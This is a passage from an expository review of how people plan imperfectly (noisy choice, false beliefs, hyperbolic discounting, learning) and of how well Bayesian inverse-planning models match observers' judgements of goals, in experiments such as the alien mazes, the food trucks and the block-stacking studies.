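For example, a cyclist passes ten junctions equally often. Turning left is better by one point at nine, and turning right is better by one point at the tenth. With β = 3, ordinary softmax predicts that the cyclist turns the wrong way at the tenth junction 5 percent of the time. With the cheapest default, this rises to 45 percent, and if β falls to 2, the cyclist always turns left. The mistakes are concentrated at the one junction that differs from the rest, whereas ordinary softmax predicts the same error rate at all ten.

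### Acting well on a false belief

Some people plan carefully and choose the best action for a world that differs from the real one. Their Q-values come from a version of the Bellman equation with believed transition probabilities p̂ in place of the true ones:

Q̂(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ p̂(s′|s,a) max Q̂(s′,a′)

A construal is a special case of a false belief, in which the person leaves something out. People can also believe in things that do not exist, or get the odds wrong.

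A commuter can take a main road, which takes 20 minutes when clear and 60 when jammed, or a back road, which always takes 30. The main road jams on one day in ten, so it takes 24 minutes on average. But the commuter thinks it jams every other day, which would make the average 40, so they take the back road and lose an average of six minutes a day. A reward learner that used the true odds would infer that the commuter likes the back road enough to give up six minutes a day for it.

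The mistaken belief can last for years, because a commuter who never takes the main road never finds out how rarely it jams. Telling the commuter the true odds would help show why they take the back road. If they then switch, their choice reflected the mistaken belief. If they stay, they may prefer the back road or take it out of habit.

The two-step experiments come close to this test. People wanted the same money before and after Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues explained the task, but their choices changed. This is good evidence that people's knowledge of transitions shapes their choices in a sequential task. It is weaker evidence of false beliefs, since people who had never formed a model of the task would also change their choices when given one. The spaceship experiment bears more directly on false beliefs. Rewards had similar effects on the next choice whether people saw the same pictures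 or different ones with the same meaning. A stored value attached to one picture should not carry over to a different picture, so Feher da Silva and Hare attribute the effect to an incorrect model of the task.

People can also be wrong about why results vary. A run of bad results may mean that an option has become worse, in which case one should learn quickly, or it may be chance, in which case one should learn slowly. *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty* (2025) varied real change and chance variation separately. Participants learned faster when the options were changing. But when the options were fairly stable, more chance variation also made them learn faster, as if they mistook chance for change. Such a person would repeatedly abandon a good route after a few unlucky trips.

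### Impatience that changes with distance

With the discount factor γ, each extra day of waiting shrinks a reward by the same proportion. Under hyperbolic discounting, the first days of waiting matter most. A reward R that is D days away is worth

R / (1 + kD)

where k sets how impatient the person is. This allows a preference to reverse as time passes. Offer someone with k = 1 a choice between 10 points on one day and 15 points on the next. Ten days ahead, the smaller reward is worth 10/11 = 0.91 and the larger one 15/12 = 1.25, so the person plans to wait. When the day comes, the smaller reward is worth 10 and the larger one 7.5, and the person takes the 10 points.

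An exponential discounter never reverses in this way. The larger reward is worth 1.5γ times as much as the smaller one at every distance, so the same option stays ahead. Softmax adds noise, especially when both rewards are far off and their values are close together, but it cannot turn a steady preference for waiting into one for not waiting. But a reward learner can detect the reversal only if it observes the same offer at different distances.

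In a sequential task, the result depends on whether people foresee that their preferences will reverse. A naive planner expects to stick to the plan, while a sophisticated planner correctly predicts what they will do later and plans around it. For example, a student with k = 1 per hour can spend the evening at home or in the library. At home, they can either watch television an hour from now, which is worth 10 points at that moment, or study, which brings 24 points three hours from now. The library has no television, and studying there brings the same 24 points, but the student immediately loses half a point by walking there.

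At the start of the evening, television is worth 10/2 = 5 and studying at home is worth 24/4 = 6. Studying in the library is worth 5.5 once the walk is taken into account. The naive student goes home, intending to study. An hour later, television is worth 10 and studying only 24/3 = 8, so they watch television. The sophisticated student foresees this, so they value going home at 5 and walk to the library.

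The naive student behaves exactly like someone who prefers television, or like an exponential discounter with a low γ, and only the student's earlier intentions reveal the difference. The sophisticated student is easier to identify, because they make an extra effort to remove an option. A full-horizon planner with any fixed γ would rank studying at home above studying in the library, which takes more effort for the same benefit. A reward learner that assumed such a planner could explain regular trips to the library only by inferring that the student likes being there.

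Most of the evidence for hyperbolic discounting comes from one-shot choices between a smaller amount soon and a larger amount later. These choices show how steeply people discount at different delays, but not whether a person would abandon a plan halfway through or give something up in advance to avoid doing so. A reward learner therefore has to rely on assumptions about both.

### Demonstrators who are still learning

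A demonstrator's choices can improve even when the best action stays the same. A new player explores and makes mistakes, then gradually does less of both. There is strong evidence of this in sequential tasks. The four-in-a-row players searched deeper with practice, and some of Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues' volunteers discovered the structure of the task for themselves. When the demonstrator is still learning, the early part of a recording reflects their ignorance more than their preferences.

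*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* works out what an observer can infer in theory. It starts with a very weak assumption, called no regret. A person's regret after T choices is

T × (reward of the best action) − (total reward received)

and a no-regret learner is one whose regret per choice shrinks towards zero. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an observer can do almost as well as such a learner simply by guessing that the last action taken is the best one. The observer's total loss is then at most one point more than the learner's regret.

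But the observer may learn nothing about the other actions. Someone who always takes the first action has no regret if that action is worth 1 and the others are worth 0, or if all the actions are equally good. No amount of data distinguishes the two cases, and the difference matters once the first action becomes unavailable.

A learner who makes softmax choices reveals more, because they also take worse actions, at frequencies that reflect those actions' values. In this version, the learner's value estimates approach the true values, and the observer knows β. The observer infers the rewards from how often the learner takes each action. If the learner's total estimation error grows no faster than the square root of the number of choices, the observer's average error also shrinks towards zero.

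The error caused by early learning can shrink slowly. Suppose a person chooses at random 50 times among the three actions worth 10, 9 and 5 before learning their values, then chooses with β = 1. After 50 more choices, the observer estimates the gap between the best and worst actions as 1.1 points instead of 5. After another 1,000, the estimate is still only 3.6. An experienced person takes the worst action about once in 200 choices, so the roughly 17 times they took it while learning still make up most of the count. Discarding the early choices would solve the problem if the observer knew when the learning had ended.

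The assumption that a learner's estimates approach the truth fails for the commuter who never tries the main road. The theory also doesn't account for limits on planning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* notes that a perfect softmax chooser would have to estimate every value perfectly, and leaves learners with limited rationality to future work.

Researchers also haven't settled which rule people learn by. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) combined neural networks with cognitive models and found that people's choices depend on a richer memory of the past than a single running value for each option. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (2026) analyses a task in which people repeatedly chose among four keys that paid between 1 and 100 points. In the model found by AI, the latest reward from a key replaced its old value,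 while the values of the other keys drifted towards the average of recent rewards. A good result should therefore encourage a person to repeat their last choice, but good results further back should encourage them to switch, a pattern the classic learning rule does not predict.

### Noise in learning and noise in choice

Learning can be noisy as well as slow. If a person misjudges how much to revise an estimate, the update becomes

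Q(a) ← Q(a) + α(r − Q(a)) + ε

where ε is a random error that tends to be larger when the revision is larger. A single choice that results from this error looks the same as a softmax mistake. The difference appears afterwards, because the wrong estimate stays in memory. Someone who underrates the better of two restaurants after one noisy update will keep going to the other, and will miss the meals that would have corrected the estimate.

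Lee, Rouault and Wyart (2023), in *Adaptive tuning of human learning and choice variability to unexpected uncertainty*, tried to measure noise in learning separately from noise in choice. Participants chose repeatedly between two options with varying rewards. The analysis covered 154 people in one dataset and 142 in another. A model had to include both kinds of noise to fit the choices. People with noisier choices switched between the options much more often (a correlation of 0.71), while people with noisier learning switched slightly less often (−0.14). Both kinds of noise were associated with less accurate choices.

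The two kinds of noise also responded differently when the better option could change without warning. Choices became noisier, while learning became more precise. A model with a single β would blend these opposite changes and treat an error that lasts for several choices as a series of unrelated slips.

Lee and colleagues' experiment used one-step choices, so it cannot show how far an error in a learned value would spread to earlier decisions. In a longer task, misjudging the value of one state could also affect every earlier decision that leads to it, so one noisy update might send a person down the wrong route for some time.

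## How well Bayesian inverse planning predicts observers' judgements

People watching someone take a wrong turn form an opinion, often within a few steps, about where that person is trying to go, even though they can't see the person's habits, false beliefs or half-learned values. According to the theory of inverse planning, they infer the goal by applying Bayes' rule to a model of how agents plan. Psychologists test the theory by calculating what an ideal Bayesian observer would conclude from a path and comparing the result with people's judgements.

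### The computation, one step at a time

The calculation works like Bayesian IRL, but with possible goals in place of candidate reward functions. Softmax again gives the probability of each action. The observer repeats the calculation after every action, using the latest posterior as the new prior.

Suppose an agent stands to the left of a wall with a gap in it. Goal A is at the top right and goal B at the bottom right, and each step costs one point. Going around the top of the wall takes 10 steps to A and 13 to B. Going through the gap takes 11 steps to A and 10 to B. With β = 1, the agent goes around the wall with probability

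P(around|A) = e⁻¹⁰ / (e⁻¹⁰ + e⁻¹¹) = 0.73

if it wants A, and

P(around|B) = e⁻¹³ / (e⁻¹³ + e⁻¹⁰) = 0.05

if it wants B. If both goals were equally likely beforehand, then after seeing the agent go around the wall, the observer gives A a probability of 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.05), or 0.94.

The agent next takes a step that suits both goals equally, which leaves this probability unchanged. It then turns towards B. Compared with the alternative, this turn makes the trip to A two steps longer and the trip to B two steps shorter, so the agent would make it with probability 0.12 if it wanted A and 0.88 if it wanted B. An observer who assumes the goal never changes still gives A a probability of 0.68.

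Other observers might allow for the agent changing its goal. Suppose the agent has a 25 percent chance of redrawing its goal after each action, with A and B equally likely. Before the second step, the probability of A falls from 0.94 to 0.75 × 0.94 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.83. If the agent redraws its goal after every action, only its last movement affects the inference. The table gives the probability of A under each assumption.

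| What the agent has just done | Fixed goal | Changing goals | Last movement only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gone around the wall | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Taken a step that suits both goals | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Turned towards B | 0.68 | 0.29 | 0.12 |

A lower β weakens all the evidence, including the evidence for A from a trip around the wall. With β = 0.5, the fixed-goal observer therefore ends at 0.56 instead of 0.68.

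### Watching aliens in a maze

Baker and colleagues compared these assumptions in 2009. In their first experiment, 16 participants watched animated dots, described as aliens, move through a grid towards one of three marked goals. A wall stood in the way, sometimes with a gap in it. Each of the 99 animations paused before the alien arrived, and participants chose the most likely goal and rated the others against it. The researchers converted the ratings to probabilities and averaged them across participants.

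The researchers tested four models: one with a fixed goal, one with changing goals, one in which the alien could have one subgoal on the way, and a heuristic that used only the last movement. The second and third experiments gave observers different tasks. The researchers fitted the models to some of the items and scored them on others. The table shows how well each model's predictions correlated with people's average judgements.

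| Model | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goals | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| One subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last movement only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In Experiment 1 the heuristic did almost as well as the best model, although it ignores nearly the whole path. The two made similar predictions for most of the animations. When an alien heads steadily for one goal, its last movement points the same way as the rest of its path, so any sensible rule picks the right goal.

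All of the heuristic's largest errors, and most of those of the fixed-goal and subgoal models, came from trials in which the wall had a gap and the alien had just passed the wall. When an alien had gone around the wall and its latest steps suited A and B equally, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B. The heuristic ignores the trip around the wall, so it gave the two about equal ratings whatever the value of β. When the alien then turned towards B, people switched to favouring B. The fixed-goal model still favoured A, and the subgoal model moved only weakly towards B. Only the changing-goals model matched people's judgements at both points.

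When the gap in the wall was filled in, the alien made exactly the same movements, but people now rated A and B about equally likely until it turned. With no gap, an alien heading for B would also have had to go around the wall. People were evidently considering what else the alien could have done, which a rule based only on its movements cannot explain. These comparisons are much better evidence for inverse planning than a lead of 0.01 in the overall correlation.

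In Experiment 2, another 16 people judged 95 items. For each, they saw a longer path and then judged which goal the alien had at an earlier point. An observer who assumes a fixed goal must give the same answer for every point on a path, because all the evidence bears on the same goal. People's answers changed along the path, so the correlations for the fixed-goal and subgoal models fell sharply. The heuristic did well again, since it also allows the goal to change.

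### What the fitted β measures

The best-fitting β for the changing-goals model was 2 in Experiment 1 and 0.5 in Experiment 2. If each step costs one point, an agent with β = 2 is 7.4 times as likely to choose a route as one that is a step longer, while an agent with β = 0.5 is only 1.6 times as likely. Taken literally, these values mean that observers in Experiment 2 thought the aliens were far more erratic than observers in Experiment 1 did, although the aliens followed the same set of paths.

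Baker and colleagues suggest two reasons for the lower β in Experiment 2. The instructions mentioned that scientists were unsure how the aliens decided where to go, which may have led people to expect more noise. Judging an earlier point may also have been harder, leaving people less sure of their answers. In that case, the lower β would reflect people's doubt about their own judgements rather than a belief about the aliens, but the two can't be distinguished from the fitted value.

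Other parts of a model also affect its β. The fixed-goal model needed a β of 0.5 in Experiment 1 because it could explain a change of direction only as noise. For the changing-goals model, the fitted chance of a new goal rose from 0.25 to 0.65 between the experiments while β fell, so the two parameters may account for some of the same judgements. The paper reports a lower β for every model in Experiment 2, but its plots show the same best values for the fixed-goal model and the heuristic in both experiments. These values are not reliable measures of how erratic people are, or even of how erratic observers think they are.

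### Detours that look deliberate

Experiment 3 tested whether people would attribute a hidden purpose to a detour. The 23 participants watched an alien travel to a visible goal up to four times. After each trip, they rated which of two routes it would take from a new starting point. One went straight to the goal, and the other passed through a square where the alien might have been stopping on purpose.

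People expected the indirect route when the earlier detours were long, and even more when the alien had passed through the same square from several starting points. They didn't expect it when the alien had only been avoiding a wall. The subgoal model predicted these judgements well. The fixed-goal model always predicted the direct route. In the changing-goals model, each detour was a change of goal, and more detours would follow at random.

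A subgoal can explain any detour, so an observer could infer one every time an agent wanders. A Bayesian observer avoids this by spreading the prior probability of a subgoal over all the places where it could be. The grid had 136 squares. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance of a subgoal, and that it is equally likely to be on any square. The odds are then 136 to 1 in favour of no subgoal over a subgoal on a particular square. If each detour through that square is eight times as likely when the alien wants to stop there as when it has no subgoal, the odds against a stop are still 17 to 1 after one detour, but after three they are nearly 4 to 1 in favour.

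The best model changed from one experiment to the next, which is a concern because a theory that allows any kind of goal can fit almost anything. Baker and colleagues addressed this by calculating how well each model explained the aliens' paths, without using people's ratings. In every experiment, the model that best explained the paths also best predicted the ratings, so a Bayesian observer could have worked out from the paths which kind of goal to expect. This is a reasonable defence, although they considered only four models and designed the paths themselves.

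### Adding beliefs and costs

The models in these experiments assumed that aliens knew the whole maze. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) let the agent's beliefs differ from the truth. In a typical scenario, a hungry student leaves his office and sees a Korean food truck. He walks past it and around a building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and turns back to the Korean one. Observers concluded that he most wanted Mexican food and had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building, although no Mexican truck appeared in the scene.

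To reach this conclusion, an observer has to consider belief and desire together. Suppose looking behind the building costs the student 2 points, and he gives the Mexican truck a probability p of being there. Leaving the Lebanese truck aside, he should look if

p × (value of Mexican − value of Korean) > 2

If he thinks he has an even chance of finding Mexican food, it must be worth at least 4 points more to him. If he thinks the chance is only one in ten, it must be worth at least 20 points more. We can't tell from his walk alone whether he thought he was likely to find Mexican food or wanted it very much. By turning back, he also shows that he prefers Korean food to Lebanese by enough to justify the return trip.

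The full model represents what the agent can see from each place, how this changes the agent's beliefs, and how beliefs and desires lead to softmax choices. The researchers compared it with versions that omitted parts of the model and with a set of movement cues, such as whether the agent had moved towards a truck. In the first experiment, 16 people judged the agent's desires and beliefs in 73 scenarios.

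In the second experiment, 176 people inferred where three food carts were from the agent's path alone. They knew that he preferred cart A to B and B to C, and that A or B might be closed. In one example he looks north, checks the west and returns north without checking the east. People overwhelmingly concluded that B was in the north and A in the west. If he had found C in the west, he would have looked for A in the east, so he must have found A there, closed. The table gives the cross-validated correlations.

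| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Cart locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Agent always knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement cues | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Removing costs or false beliefs from the model also worsened its predictions of how observers judged desires, as expected if people infer beliefs and desires jointly. Movement cues predicted judgements of beliefs almost as well as the full model, but they had ten fitted weights in the first experiment and 48 in the second, where they still did poorly. The full model needed no new structure for the second task.

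The first experiment was less demanding than it looks, because its 73 scenarios fall into seven types, such as going straight to the near truck or checking the far spot and returning. Once Baker and colleagues controlled for type, the correlation between the model's predictions for individual scenarios and people's judgements was 0.07 for desires and 0.28 for beliefs. The high overall correlation for desires therefore came from distinguishing the seven types. However, people's desire ratings barely varied within types, where the model also predicted less variation for desires than for beliefs.

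Observers can be as unsure of an agent's costs as of its desires. Gweon, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2016) propose that even young children expect agents to maximise reward minus cost, an idea they call the naïve utility calculus. Suppose a hiker walks eight dry steps around a three-step patch of mud to collect a crate, and each dry step costs one point. If the hiker chose well, each muddy step must cost more than 8/3 points, and the crate must be worth more than 8. An observer who inferred only goals would learn only that the hiker wanted the crate. In *The naïve utility calculus*, a Bayesian model that infers costs and rewards together matched people's judgements better than simple goal inference did.

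### From grids to bodies and relationships

Most of these agents were dots or triangles moving on a grid. Two studies from 2026 extend inverse planning to richer situations. Shah, Saeed and colleagues (2026), in *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans*, gave their model a jointed body and a physics simulator. The model plans how to rearrange blocks and assigns each plan a probability proportional to exp(−κE), where E is the energy of the movement and κ plays the role of β. The physics matters because pulling out one block can let the blocks above it drop into place, which saves the agent several moves.

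Each of the three experiments had 60 participants. In the first, participants saw a hand reach for a block and judged which of two arrangements the person was aiming for, or saw the final arrangement and judged which of two first moves the person had made. In the second, they judged whether someone had used one hand or two. In the third, they rated how hard it would be for an agent to cross a row of platforms. The model's correlations with average ratings were 0.88, 0.93 and 0.91. These were higher than the correlations for a planner without physics, several simple heuristics and ChatGPT 5.0, which OpenAI has since superseded.

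Some pairs of platforms differed only in material, with one made of wood and the other of stone. People and the full model both rated the lighter wooden platforms as harder to cross, but the planner without physics did not distinguish between the two. Like the filled gap in the alien mazes, this small change to the scene provides clearer evidence than the overall correlation.

Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, added a cost that depends on how well people know each other. In six experiments with 1,554 participants in total, people read short stories about pairs of people, most of them about sharing food. Two people might bite from the same burrito, fetch a knife to divide it, or walk away. In its simplest form, the social cost in the model is

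discomfort = risk of the action × (1 − intimacy)

Suppose biting from the same burrito has a risk of 10 points and fetching a knife takes 4 points of effort. A couple with an intimacy of 0.9 would feel 1 point of discomfort from sharing bites, so they share. Colleagues with an intimacy of 0.1 would feel 9 points, so they fetch the knife. If the colleagues share bites anyway, an observer should suspect that a knife was very hard to get and that they badly wanted the food.

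People's judgements followed this pattern. They inferred a stronger desire when people in a formal relationship shared food, and a closer relationship when people shared bites without being very hungry. The model's predictions correlated at 0.99 with average changes in judgement. With weights fitted only to the food stories, the model also predicted judgements about other kinds of closeness, such as sharing a bed or a secret, with a correlation of 0.98. This second test is better than the first because the weights were not fitted to the new stories.

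A language model listed the alternative actions for each story and scored their appeal, effort and risk. Since language models learn from human writing, these scores may already contain much of what people know about the situations in the stories. The simpler models used the same scores, so the full model's advantage must come from how it combines them. But one simpler model had no term for relationships and the other had none for desire or effort, so neither was likely to reproduce the full pattern of judgements.

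### What a high correlation can hide

A model can correlate highly with average ratings and still predict individual observers poorly. Suppose each person's ratings combine a pattern shared by everyone with individual variation that has three times the variance of the shared pattern. A model that captured the shared pattern perfectly would correlate at 0.98 with the average of 60 people's ratings, but at only 0.5 with one person's. Chen and colleagues averaged across stories as well as people, so their correlation of 0.99 shows that the model captured the effects of relationship, desire and effort, but not that it could predict one reader's response to one story.

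Averages can also make people look more Bayesian than they are. If eight of 16 observers are certain that an alien wants A and the other eight are certain that it wants B, the average probability is 0.5 for each goal. A Bayesian observer who couldn't tell which goal the alien had would also give 0.5 for each. To show that observers' confidence is graded, researchers need to report how individual ratings are distributed.

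Correlation ignores differences in scale, too. If people rate a goal's probability as 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 on three trials and a model predicts 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the correlation is 1. Similarly, in the food-truck study, the movement cues' predictions for beliefs covered too narrow a range and mostly fell into two clusters, but still reached a correlation of 0.77.

*Interactive cognitive maps support flexible behavior under threat* (Wise, Charpentier and colleagues, 2023) used a stricter measure. In its first experiment, 150 people played a game in which they collected coins while avoiding a computer-controlled predator. The predator was attracted to either trees, red ground or the player's own character. Players predicted its moves and, after each game, rated how much it liked each of the three.

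A Bayesian model that tests possible sets of reward weights against the predator's moves predicted these ratings best. It clearly beat several rivals, including a version of maximum entropy IRL, which could not handle an attraction to a moving player. But its adjusted R² was only 0.09, which leaves most of the variation in people's ratings unexplained. The next best model scored −0.34, which is worse than predicting the average rating every time. Unlike a correlation, this measure penalises predictions that are too high, too low or too extreme, and the researchers appear to have pooled individual ratings instead of averaging them first. An R² of 0.09 is therefore compatible with a correlation of 0.3 or with a much higher one.

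The model that best fitted players' predictions of the next move combined planning from the predator's true preferences with an expectation that the predator would keep moving in the directions it had favoured before. Planning had an average weight of 87 percent, and for many individual players, planning alone fitted best.

We also can't tell from the high correlations how much noise observers expect in agents' choices. In the third alien experiment, the subgoal model did very well with any β of 2 or more. Shah and colleagues likewise found that their results hardly depended on κ. If many values fit equally well, the data support the idea that observers expect agents to choose efficient plans, but they don't support the precise exponential form of softmax.

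Some of the researchers' choices also favoured the theory. Baker and colleagues generated 78 food-truck scenarios and left out five because the agent's behaviour did not fit the assumption of rationality. Shah and colleagues excluded 23 of 83 people from their first experiment because they gave inconsistent answers to repeated problems. Researchers normally screen out inattentive participants, but this criterion may also have removed some people who found the problems ambiguous.

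Observers also had few goals to choose from: three letters in a maze, three food trucks or two arrangements of blocks. When the experimenter lists the possibilities, the prior matters little. Someone watching a stranger walk through a city has to think of possible destinations before comparing them, and a model that ranks three options well may not explain how people do this.

Response times provide a check that doesn't depend on ratings. In the two block experiments, Shah and colleagues found that people answered faster when the model favoured one answer more strongly over the other, with correlations of −0.54 and −0.59. The model explained response times better than people's own ratings did. But the planner without physics explained them equally well in the second experiment, so the times support planning in general more than this particular model.

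### Agreement with observers and accuracy about people

A Bayesian model can match observers' judgements closely while both are wrong about the person being judged. Most of these experiments could not have detected such shared errors, because the agents were fictional. The researchers drew the aliens' paths and invented the hungry student and the people sharing a burrito, so they could compare observers' judgements with the model's but not with what a real agent wanted.

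The predator game is an exception, because Wise and colleagues knew the predator's reward weights. In that game, 99.3 percent of observers rated the predator's preferences more accurately than they would have without learning anything. But the researchers had told them that it was attracted to only one of the three features, and in this experiment it always made the best move for that preference. The observers' success with an agent that planned as the theory assumes doesn't show that they would be right about a person who has habits, overlooks shortcuts or stops planning after three steps.

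The person who walks from work to the post office by way of a café, because that route is easier to plan, adds two steps to the trip. With β = 1, someone with no interest in the café should take this detour only 12 percent of the time. Suppose an observer starts out thinking there is one chance in a thousand that the person wants to visit the café, in which case they would always go that way. Each trip past the café multiplies the odds that the person wants to visit it by about 8.4, so after five trips the odds are more than 40 to 1. People in the third alien experiment reasoned in much this way about repeated detours. A subgoal model could match such an observer's judgements perfectly, but the judgements would be wrong, because the person goes past the café only to make the route easier to plan.

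Baker and colleagues recognise this problem. They suggest that inferences about movement through space may often be correct, because finding food at a reasonable distance is an ancient problem that people may have evolved to solve efficiently. They think observers may overestimate how rational people are in other areas, which could be why demonstrations of irrational choice are so surprising.

The first part of this argument is plausible for simple trips. The Pittsburgh taxi drivers mostly followed routes close to the fastest one, and most people in da Silva Castanheira and colleagues' mazes took nearly the shortest path. But some people in Ho, Cohen and Griffiths's mazes kept walking around notched blocks and missing shortcuts. So even in navigation, an observer who assumed good planning would sometimes mistake an oversight for a preference.

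How often this happens may depend on how observers predict other people's actions. They might use a general theory that people act rationally, or imagine themselves in the other person's place and use their own planning abilities. Baker and colleagues note that their results fit both accounts. If observers use their own planning abilities, their judgements should share the limits of those abilities. Someone who habitually overlooks notches would see nothing odd in another person walking around a block, and would be less likely to invent a reason for it.

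Baker and colleagues propose distinguishing the accounts by measuring how observers themselves plan in a task, then testing whether inverting those plans predicts the observers' judgements of others. If the experimenters also recorded real people pursuing known payoffs in the same task, they could check whether those judgements were right.

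## What observers assume about other people's mistakes

A person who goes to work without their keys and can't get back in that evening has planned badly, but nobody watching would conclude that they didn't want to go home. A full-horizon softmax planner with the goal of getting home would almost never forget the keys, because the mistake loses so much reward. An observer who expected such planning would therefore treat the forgotten keys as evidence that the person didn't want to go home.

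Many inverse-planning models make this assumption. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) presents a model that infers goals from situations described in words. The model uses a softmax rule, which the paper acknowledges covers only non-systematic deviations from the best plan. Several groups of psychologists have tested whether observers also allow for systematic mistakes.

### Agents that plan a little at a time

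*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) replaces the perfect planner with one that searches for a while, carries out its plan and then searches again. Before each search, the planner draws a random budget, the number of states it may examine. The budget is drawn as if the planner continued after each state with probability q and stopped the r-th time it failed to continue. With r = 2 and q = 0.9, the budget averages 18 states.

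The search is a noisy version of A\*, a standard algorithm that estimates the total length of a route through each state s:

f(s) = c(s) + h(s)

Here c(s) is the number of steps needed to reach s, and h(s) is a rough guess at how many remain. Ordinary A\* always examines the state with the lowest total, f(s) = c(s) + h(s), next. The noisy version picks a state with probability proportional to exp(−f(s)/γ), where γ sets the amount of noise. With γ = 0.5, a state with a total of 10 is 7.4 times as likely to be examined next as one with a total of 11. When the budget runs out, the agent follows the path to the last state it examined. It plans again when it reaches the end of that path or when something unexpected happens.

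Wrong steps come in runs because the noise is in the planner's search. If an agent takes five steps in the wrong direction, each making its trip two steps longer, softmax with β = 1 gives each wrong step a probability of 12 percent and all five about 1 in 42,000. A planner with a limited search budget can take all five wrong steps after one bad search.

The planner draws a new budget for every search, so this part of its error doesn't carry over from one trip to the next, but the rough guess h stays the same. If h doesn't account for locked doors, the agent underestimates every route with a door in it and can make the same mistake on each trip.

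A later version of this planner, in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024), chooses by softmax over Q-values that it estimates by limited search. It keeps the softmax formula and drops only the assumption that the agent knows the true Q-values.

To infer a goal, an observer has to reason backwards through this planner from the agent's actions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do this with sequential inverse plan search, an algorithm that starts with a set of hypotheses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan that the noisy planner has produced for it. After every step the agent takes, the algorithm gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted the step. It extends a hypothetical plan only when the agent has reached the end of it. When a few hypotheses hold most of the weight, the algorithm copies them and drops the unlikely ones. It can also bring back a discarded goal that the agent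 now seems to be approaching, or revise a plan from the point where it departed from the agent's path. The probability of a goal is the share of the total weight held by hypotheses with that goal.

Assuming that the agent plans only a little at a time also reduces the computation the observer has to do. Softmax inference needs the Q-values of the whole task for every possible goal. In a maze puzzle with about 100,000 states, sequential inverse plan search examined about 2,100 states on average, while the ordinary softmax calculation had not converged after 250,000.

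In a pilot study, eight people watched ten paths through this maze, six of which contained detours or ended in failure. Their average judgements correlated at 0.89 with the limited planner's and at 0.51 with a softmax model's. When the agent in one path picked up a key and then turned back to fetch another, people changed their minds about its goal. The softmax model's inference did not change, because the model treats undoing a few steps as ordinary noise. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues generally ran the softmax model at a preset noise level, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

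### Mistaken goals, plans and actions

Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, gave softmax a fairer test by fitting its noise level to people's judgements. Their own model gives an agent three separate ways to go wrong:

- **Goals.** At each step, the agent may swap its goal for a similar one, or correct an earlier swap. A person spelling "fiery" might aim for "firey" for a while.
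- **Plans.** The agent searches with a limited budget, as in the earlier model, and may commit itself to a bad plan.
- **Actions.** With a small fixed probability, the agent does something other than what it planned, choosing at random among the other available actions.

Unlike softmax, the last mechanism does not make worse errors less likely, so a slip of the hand is as likely to ruin the plan as to waste a second.

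In the first experiment, an agent moved through a maze to collect one of three coloured gems, some behind locked doors. Each key opened only one door. The 16 animations included efficient routes, false steps, detours to fetch forgotten keys, and routes that left the agent unable to reach its gem. Each animation paused several times so that participants could choose the gem or gems the agent most likely wanted. Participants earned more for accurate answers. Alanqary and colleagues analysed the answers of 18 people.

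In one animation, the agent wanted the red gem, which lay behind two doors. It used its key on the first door without collecting the other two keys, walked up to the second door and was stuck. People recognised that it wanted the red gem as soon as it opened the first door, although they could see it would never reach it. The softmax model's probability for red fell at that moment, because a perfect planner that wanted red would have fetched the other keys first. Its probability for the yellow gem rose, since that was the only gem the agent could still reach.

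Across all the animations, the full model's judgements correlated with people's at 0.87, higher than any rival model's. But two models that allowed only for noisy actions, including softmax, did slightly better on the animations with false steps. Both did much worse when the agent had planned badly.

Softmax could come close to people's judgements only with a β that made the agent's choices almost random. The fitted value was 0.125, the lowest that the researchers tried. If the agent loses one point per step, this β makes it only 1.3 times as likely to step towards its goal as directly away from it.

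In the second experiment, 27 people watched an agent stack lettered blocks to spell one of five words. The full model again did best overall, with a correlation of 0.86. When the agent stacked P, A, E and R, people were already confident that it wanted "pear". The softmax model favoured words such as "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from "paer".

The full model's advantage came mainly from these misspellings. Other models slightly outperformed it on animations with mistaken plans or actions, and even softmax did well when the agent had planned badly. Alanqary and colleagues suspect softmax did well there because the agent corrected its bad plans within one or two moves, so they looked like slips. A model of noisy actions therefore seems to be enough for brief mistakes, but mistakes that last or can't be undone call for a model of planning.

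These correlations probably overstate the full model's accuracy somewhat. The researchers wrote the animations to contain the kinds of mistake the model allows for, and they fitted its parameters to the same judgements they used to score it. The full model still kept most of its lead under the other parameter settings they checked.

Observers could infer an agent's goal without being able to identify its mistakes. After the last two animations, the researchers asked participants whether the agent had made a mistake. When it had, 81 percent noticed in the gem maze experiment and 70 percent in the block experiment. But in the block experiment, people correctly identified the mistaken actions only 20 percent of the time. Asking observers to label a demonstrator's errors would therefore be an unreliable way to decide which kinds of error to include in a model of the demonstrator.

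### Temptation and ignorance

The agents in these mazes knew the whole task, and their preferences never changed over time. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) studied what observers infer about people who lack information or give in to temptation. Their scenes show a person walking through a neighbourhood with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut chain. In one scene, the person takes the shortest route towards the café but enters a donut shop on the way. In another, the person reaches the café by a longer route that avoids that donut shop.

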